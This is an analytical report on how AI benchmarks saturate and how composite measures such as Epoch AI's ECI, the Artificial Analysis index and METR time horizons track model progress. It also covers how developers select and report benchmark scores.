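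### Whether hiding the items helps

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that owners should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. This is the study's most important practical claim, since many evaluators now hide their test items at considerable cost, but the evidence for it is limited.

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the share would be 50%, with a standard error of 25 points. Even if none were, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time, because 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. A simple count therefore could not have reached the usual 5% threshold, however well secrecy worked. The team compared index values, which carry more information than a count, but four private benchmarks are still too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

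Owners keep items secret mainly so that scores reflect ability rather than memory. If models improve fast enough, scores can reach 100% as quickly without memorization as with it. A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models would all score 90% on 400 items, but one has memorized enough answers to score 98%. The 8-point gap lowers *S* from 1 to about 0.3, although the test is now a worse guide to which model is best.

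The conclusion that hidden tests also wear out is right, however, and FrontierMath's top tier is a good example.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 because models were getting too good at the first three tiers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that most of the 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers. They spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

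The best score at launch was about 5%. Across all attempts by all models, AI had solved three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Scores then rose quickly:

| Version of Tier 4 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4 | 2% |
| 1 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% |
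| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 90% |
| 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

Some of the early scores are rough. Grok 4 scored 2% by solving one problem out of 48, and errors connecting to its developer's service affected eight others, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%, which is 40 problems solved out of 41.

In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. By then, AI models had between them solved every problem at least once. Astra had solved the last remaining problem, written by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

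By Akhtar and colleagues' index, Tier 4 was not saturated. Vellum, a software company, reproduced scores from OpenAI's announcement that put Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% (one problem fewer than the 90% above) and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%. If these three, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were the top five, first and fifth were 24 points apart and *S* had a low value of about 0.18. *S* has a high value of about 0.78 on the FrontierMath Erdős problems, where Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero.

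The index gives these odd results because it measures only how closely the top models' scores are bunched. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that everyone passes from one that everyone fails. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that bunching at low scores is stagnation. LiveBench's index was 0.99 with scores of only about 79%. Anyone using the index therefore has to check the top score too.

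Epoch AI's verdict was about whether the test left room for a better model to score higher. Tier 4 could still show that Astra was ahead of Opus 5, but Astra's successor could beat Astra's score by only one problem, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

### Progress and corrected answers

The table overstates how fast models improved between the two versions. For version 2, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so models could get credit for answers the old key had marked wrong.

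The published counts limit how much the corrections can have added. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on version 1, or 18 of the 48 private problems. Even if it had really solved all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have had 30 of the 41 private problems in version 2 right, or 73%. Astra got 40, so the corrections can't account for the last ten unless GPT-5.4 Pro had a very unlucky run.

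A more likely figure for GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 is about 60%. Around 30 of the 48 old problems were sound, and if the 18 it solved were all among these, it solved 60% of them. This assumes that the corrected problems are about as hard as the others. On that estimate, a little over a third of the 60-point rise from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra was due to corrections, and the rest was due to better models.

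Corrections explain little of the earlier rise from 5% to 38%, because nearly the whole answer key stayed the same. Epoch AI fixed two faulty problems in January 2026, which changed the scores of a few models by a problem or two. It had also given models ten times as many tokens from November 2025, because a growing number of models were running out. Part of the improvement came from letting models work for longer, although a model needs some ability to use the extra tokens.

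Memorization is another possible explanation, because OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern, though Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. This evidence covers only GPT-5.4 Pro, not Astra, which is a later model.

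### Harder subsets, new versions and retirement

The easiest way to make a benchmark harder is to drop the easy items. This spreads the scores out, but it adds less information than the wider spread suggests. In the 400-item example, the first model misses 32 items and the fifth misses 40. Suppose the owner keeps only the hardest 100 items, including all the ones that either model missed. The scores become 68% and 60%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 8. But the first model is still ahead by the same eight answers, and the gap has grown only from 1.0 to 1.2 standard errors. The main benefit is that the test costs about a quarter as much to run. Dropping the easy items also raises the share of items with wrong reference answers, because models tend to fail those.

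A benchmark's owners can instead change the scoring rule. Humanity's First Exam separates the top models better when they have to be right on every attempt, but this works only if the answers still marked wrong are actually wrong.

New test items give more information about how models differ. GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, had a harder successor called SuperGLUE within about a year, and MMLU-Pro followed MMLU in 2024. Many benchmarks now have version numbers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and ARC-AGI-3.

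A new version of a benchmark can correct the old test or replace it. FrontierMath's version 2 is mostly the old test with corrections, whereas ARC-AGI-3 replaced grid puzzles with games. In either case, scores from different versions are not comparable, so a published score should include the version number.

Epoch AI limits the damage from changes to Tier 4 by keeping a log that gives a date, a reason and a new version number for each one, down to software updates. After raising the token limit, it reran a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026 it corrected the wording of one problem and retested that problem only on models that had scored above 10%. Two of them solved it. Rerunning every old model on every problem would have cost far more and probably changed little.

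Some benchmarks are not worth repairing. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide, when designing a benchmark, what would lead them to revise, expand or retire it. For example, a maker could promise to retire a test once the top five models have been within two standard errors of each other for six months. Without such a rule, makers may be tempted to keep a famous test going because people still quote it. The owner of a hidden test can retire it by no longer running it, and can then publish the items for others to check. Nobody can stop developers from running a public test, so although OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, other developers can still announce theirs.

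A retired test may still be useful for weaker models. AIME 2025 barely separates the top models, but small models such as GPT-4.1 nano still fail most of it. Someone choosing a small model to save money could learn a good deal from the test, so evaluators should say which models a benchmark is saturated for.

### When saturation is good news

A benchmark may saturate because models have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, and as a sign of success if the test was valid. Evaluators can then work on harder tests, and buyers can choose between the top models by price or speed.

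Mastery, gaming and memorization all produce high scores, so they are hard to tell apart. The best check is to write new items of the same kind, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K. GPT-4o did almost as well on the new problems, so the high GSM8K scores of models like it mostly reflected mastery. A high score would have been misleading for Yi-6B-Chat, which did much worse on the new problems.

Writing another 41 problems like those in Tier 4 would be expensive, but Astra has also solved a few open Erdős problems, which is evidence that its Tier 4 score reflects real ability. However, Tier 4 requires only a final answer, and Astra failed nearly all of the Erdős problems, which require complete proofs.

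## Joining many benchmarks into one measure over time

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and FrontierMath's top tier was useful for 14 months. A longer record of progress therefore has to combine many tests, because a single test can be too hard for early models or too easy for recent ones. GPT-2 (2019) would score zero on FrontierMath, while recent models all get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

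Statisticians can link benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. GPT-5 mini, run at medium effort, scored 78% on Epoch AI's mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is harder for that model. With enough overlapping scores like these, statisticians can estimate how much harder FrontierMath is, and then compare a model tested only on the mock AIME with one tested only on FrontierMath.

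### Comparing two models through a third

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. When all the items are about equally hard, the slope is steep, so scores climb quickly as models improve. If a score is *p*, then *C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*α*.

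Suppose an old model and a new one have never taken the same test, but a third model has taken both:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested |
| Linking model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | Not tested | 73% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0. The linking model scored 88%, so its capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. It scored 12% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, which puts its capability 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 5.

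The formula predicts that the new model would score 99% on the easy test and the old model would score 2% on the hard test. Neither test alone could have measured the gap of 5 units.

But the comparison depends on the linking model. If that model had scored 20% on the hard test, perhaps because some items had leaked, the test's estimated difficulty would be 3.4 and the new model's estimated capability would be 4.4, although neither the old model nor the new one had changed. Epoch AI reduces this risk by using many linking models and leaving out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

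### Fitting the index

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values kept a perfect score from implying infinite capability.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two reference points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

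Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The formula gives this a precise but narrow meaning, which is that a 10-point increase always multiplies a model's odds on a given test, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor. The scale has no maximum, unlike an average of test scores.

Scores on real tests don't quite fit the curve, because lucky guesses raise the lowest scores and faulty items limit the highest. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well enough on them to show where the curve becomes steep.

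To estimate uncertainty, Epoch AI refits the index on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data. The table gives some of the record scores from its September 2026 analysis:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
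| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The reference models have no interval because Epoch AI chose their scores. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by less than one point, which is far too little to establish that it was the better model.

### Fourteen points a year

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the rate was 6 points a year.

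It is less certain that progress sped up this much. Ho and colleagues estimated the date of any change from the data and got April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Growth after that date was 1.95 times as fast as before. But when they ran the same procedure on synthetic data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI later found a similar but smaller acceleration (40%) in another measure, METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

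Two measures that agree can still share a fault. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, notes that benchmarks partly depend on the models of their time and suggests that the same measurement artefact might explain both accelerations. For instance, developers might have begun to concentrate their training on the mathematics and coding tasks that fill both sets of tests, which would make scores rise faster than ability in other areas.

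In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The September trend predicted 168 for that month, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174, so the score was at the top of the range.

However, the trend and the record come from different fits of the index. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November Epoch AI scored it at 169. The two figures could both be correct, because Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a test and therefore the scores of other models. New results for Astra would also have moved its score. If most of the three-point increase came from a general shift among the top models, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the earlier scale, which is above the trend but unremarkable.

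Anyone quoting an ECI score should therefore give its date, and compare models only within one release of the index. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It runs every model on the same tests and takes a weighted average. Version 5 of its index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It has nine tests:

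| Test | What the model does | Weight | Kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for office projects | 15% | Tasks |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automates work across business software | 5% | Tasks |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | Nothing |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% | Tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works on a command line | 10% | Nothing |
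| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research workflows | 15% | Nothing |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Answers |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts without making them up | 15% | Questions |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Nothing |

EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) dates this version of the index to 27 October. The 60% in the title consists of 50% for tests with private items and 10% for CritPt, which has public questions and held-out answers.

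The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of tests. Version 5 of the index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor. That drop alone adds 2 points to its index score. A buyer might want hallucination to count for more if they care a great deal about made-up facts, or for less if they run every answer through a checker.

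### What happens when the tests change

Artificial Analysis has replaced most of its Intelligence Index during 2026. In version 4.0, early in the year, it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which the best models had nearly mastered. It added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt and kept seven older tests, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

By version 5, none of those ten tests remained in its original form. Four had given way to newer or harder versions: AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. The other six had gone from the index altogether:

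- GDPval-AA (office work)
- GPQA Diamond (science questions)
- SciCode (scientific programming)
- AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents)
- IFBench (following instructions)
- 𝜏²-Bench Telecom (customer support)

The October update itself added two tests and upgraded three, so some of this turnover came in between.

Each change to the tests in an index breaks the comparison with earlier scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and 9.1% on CritPt. If each test counted for a tenth of the index, replacing MMLU-Pro with CritPt would lower Gemini's index score by 8.1 points without any change in the model.

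GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 51, and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the current version. Charting these scores together would misleadingly suggest modest progress, because they come from different versions of the index. On the ECI, Astra is at least 12 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which is most of a year's growth at the recent rate. To measure the gain on its own index, Artificial Analysis would have to run GPT-5.2 on all nine current tests.

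The ECI handles new tests better, because old scores stay in the data and a few models that have taken both old and new tests are enough to link them. But within a single version, the weighted average has the advantage that every model has taken every test under one evaluator's settings, so it doesn't need a statistical model to account for missing scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in human working time, which is easier to interpret than index points. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave AI agents the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

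Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is then

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. This is the ECI's curve again, except that difficulty comes from timing people instead of from other models' scores.

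METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If *β* were 1, a model would reach 80% on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, so o3's 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. A model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs that it doubled every four months in 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives later horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that prediction was far too low.

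### Errors in the human times

The horizon depends on good estimates of how long tasks take people, and METR often has few human attempts to base them on. METR (2026) reports that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and had estimated the times for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts too raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the estimates as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

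If every recorded human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would also double, and the growth rate would stay the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

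The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models before o3 passed through that flat range, so part of the growth in their horizons may have required little improvement in ability.

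### Too few long tasks

Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's tasks had become too easy to give a more precise estimate. Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026).

Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite are 20 that each take a person 12 hours, and that *β* is 1. The horizon is then 12 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures on those tasks:

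| Tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 18 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 36 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 108 hours |

If a model solves 15 of the 20 tasks, the standard error is about two tasks, so luck alone could move the estimate from 36 hours to well below 24 or above 60. Faulty tasks also distort the estimate. If two of the 20 were impossible, even a model that solved all the others could not score above 108 hours.

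METR's larger suite reduced the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but models soon became too capable for that suite as well. If horizons had kept doubling every four months after Opus 4.6, the longest would have reached about 60 hours by November 2026, or a week and a half of full-time work. Timing several experts on tasks that long would be slow and very expensive.

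Kinniment and colleagues' November report for METR has "getting harder to measure" in its title. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A longer horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can choose a research direction, even if both would take a person the same time.

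METR knew from the start that its result might not hold for other kinds of work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to tasks such as driving and using a computer, but often with less reliable data.

### What the shared factor explains

All three measures reduce a model to one number, which is reasonable only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. They largely do. Ho and colleagues' single capability number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

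The combined measure also predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and got an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median *R*² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Combining many tests therefore removes some of the noise in each.

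These figures overstate the evidence for a single factor. The 71% and 81% measure how well the curve fits the same scores used to draw it. The models also span several years, during which nearly everything improved at once. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Similarly, a factor that separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 on almost any test may be much less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

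### What it hides

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are a good example. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

Astra leads on the general index, but a company choosing a model for programming has reason to consider Fable 5.1 first. Astra's scores on the two abilities differ by 6 points, or about five months of progress at the recent rate, so its general score describes neither ability well.

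An earlier analysis of Epoch AI's data found that two factors explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability. The second, nicknamed "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted and several Claude models doing worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

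The mix of benchmarks determines which abilities count as general. Ho and colleagues think their mix probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method takes one average score per benchmark, so splitting a test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. Abilities that no benchmark covers don't count. Hong found that even the two models that lead the ECI fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

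*General capability* compares the ECI to IQ. The equal spacing of IQ scores comes from the assumptions behind the scale, so a step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. This is a fair objection to statements such as "progress is twice as fast", because using a different S-shaped curve could stretch one part of the ECI and squeeze another.

Measuring gaps in time avoids that problem. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, scored 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass that level, a little over four months earlier. Stretching the scale would change the scores but not their order, so the gap would still be about four months. Noise in the scores still makes the gap uncertain. Kimi K3's 90% interval extends roughly 2.5 points either way, which is about two months of progress.

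### Selective results

An index can also be wrong because its inputs are incomplete. Epoch AI takes its scores on some older benchmarks from developers' reports, and developers choose which results to announce. A model's ECI rises if its developer leaves out tests on which the model does worse than its general level. Omitting hard tests doesn't by itself raise the ECI, since the formula takes difficulty into account.

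Suppose a model performs at a level of 170 on four mathematics tests and 160 on four coding tests. If all eight results counted equally, it would score about 165. If its developer published only the mathematics results and nobody else ran the coding tests, it would score 170. The extra five points would be enough to make the model look four months newer, and the four results would meet Epoch AI's minimum.

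Epoch AI's own runs and the independent leaderboards counter selective reporting by developers, because their results appear whether or not they favor the developer. Artificial Analysis and METR run their own tests, so a developer can't withhold a bad result. This protection is weakest for models that few outsiders have tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases entirely because its capacity is limited.

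Developers can still train for tests that are run independently, which inflates their models' benchmark scores and, in turn, their index scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models train for the tests more aggressively. If so, Kimi K3's real delay was longer than four months.

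## How AI developers choose and report benchmarks

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of scores on benchmarks they choose. A few independent tests have appeared in so many of these tables that people treat them as standards. Most others appear in only one developer's announcements.

### The path of GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 best questions from GPQA, a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, released in November 2023. They originally built GPQA for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, so they needed questions whose answers outsiders can't easily check. On the full set, experts got 65% right in their own fields, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with half an hour per question and full use of the web.

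GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA Diamond, so later models had plenty of room to improve. The test is also cheap and simple to run because it is multiple-choice and uses no tools.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rein and colleagues release GPQA |
| March 2024 | Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 reports 50.4% for its best model |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o reports 53.6% |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI opens its hub with GPQA Diamond as one of two tests |
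| 2025 | GPQA Diamond is the most popular benchmark among Western developers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra reports 96.0% |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis' new main index no longer includes it |

Developers have a good reason to report the same benchmarks as their rivals. Once one developer has published a score, another can show that its model did better, and a developer that omits the test may appear to be hiding a poor result. Each new score also makes the benchmark more useful to readers because they can compare one more model.

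The press then spreads the numbers quickly. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "potentially industry-changing" less than an hour after Anthropic's announcement. Outside evaluators could have checked the scores by then only if Anthropic had given them early access.

Buyers came across GPQA Diamond on comparison sites such as Artificial Analysis, and governments have used it too. CAISI ran it to check that its set-up for two Chinese models worked properly. In India, Agarwal and Jain (2026), both at the government's identity authority, used it to compare Indian models with foreign ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* lists scores of 78.7% for the best Indian model, 87.2% for the best foreign model of roughly comparable size and 94.1% for the best of the leading models.

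GPQA Diamond can still separate models that are far apart in ability, but it barely distinguishes the leading ones. The six models in OpenAI's September table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Developers probably keep reporting it because other developers do.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when announcing 139 models. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and only about one in seven by more than three. The announcements of 27 models highlighted no benchmarks.

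The team scored each benchmark by multiplying the number of developers that used it by the number of releases it appeared in, then taking the square root. A test that two developers use in 50 releases therefore gets the same score as one that ten developers use in ten releases. If the ranking counted only releases, a developer that released dozens of models could push its favourites to the top.

| Benchmark | Overall rank | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
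|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 12 | 8 |

The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of announcements (46.8%), and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two announcements would both have included AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

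Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes classed it as a reasoning test, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore come from different kinds of test, such as a mathematics contest and a programming contest.

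Industry authors made up 43.9% of benchmark authors overall, 52.3% for the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, and 64.5% for the highlighted benchmarks published in 2025. Developers had wholly or partly made 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI alone had made ten. Of the 36, 52.8% dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. Baack and colleagues see a growing trend, but a single year of data is weak evidence for it. Developers often publish a new test alongside a new model, so their own tests will tend to be recent in any year.

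The team also argues that criticism of a benchmark hardly affects its popularity. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its audit of the test's chemistry and biology answers. However, if the mentions had been spread evenly from the test's release in January to the end of the year, a little under half would still have come after the audit. Adoption usually grows in a test's first year, and nobody knows how much faster adoption of this one would have grown without the audit. The figure does show that the errors didn't deter most developers.

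None of the 231 benchmarks measured social bias or resistance to malicious instructions. The study left out the longer technical documents where developers usually report such results, so this finding is about what they advertise rather than what they test.

The fragmentation is real, but the 63.2% figure may exaggerate it because the study includes models that make images, audio and video, and a developer with no video model has no use for a video benchmark. The data also has some weaknesses. A single author sorted the benchmarks into categories, although the others reviewed the results, and the study lists SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark when it was released in 2024.

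### Launch tables in autumn 2026

The table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of results for six models from three developers. Only seven rows have a score for every model, and 13 have scores for OpenAI's models alone. The table includes only two of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, so it offers little basis for comparing Astra with a model from early 2025.

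Astra comes first or ties for first in 22 of the 27 rows in the table that include a rival's score. It loses by almost 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and it scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have included these losses because readers would have found them anyway.

Unlike the 2025 announcements, this one has a section on alignment, with six tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and avoids false claims. OpenAI gives no rival's score on five of the six, so readers can see that Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model but not how it compares with Claude or Gemini.

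Two companies can also report similar scores on a brand-new test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) came out shortly before OpenAI's announcement. According to Vellum, the first test in Anthropic's table was Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which OpenAI also used. Both companies give 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ slightly on Claude Opus 5 (29.0% and 30.0%) and Claude Fable 5 (24.7% and 21.4%). Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain these differences.

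In November Anthropic highlighted Claude Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index, a test missing from OpenAI's table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements instead of scores. Achievements such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours are easier to appreciate than a percentage. But like the announcements Tao complained about, such a list omits the number of failed attempts at comparable tasks.

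Readers also need to check how a developer ran each test. The Next Web (2026) repeated OpenAI's score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI got this score in its own harness, with two settings changed. Astra scored far lower in ARC Prize's standard harness.

### What missing scores conceal

Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests, and each leads on ten. If each developer publishes only the ten tests on which its model leads, a reader who sees only one developer's results will wrongly think that its model is better, even though every score is correct.

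Missing scores can also leave a strong model out of a comparison. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the best of four leading models on DeepSWE, a coding test, with 73.0%. They had no score for Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic had not published one. A month later, OpenAI's table showed the two models about equal on version 1.1 of the test, with 73.7% for Opus 5 and 72.7% for Sol.

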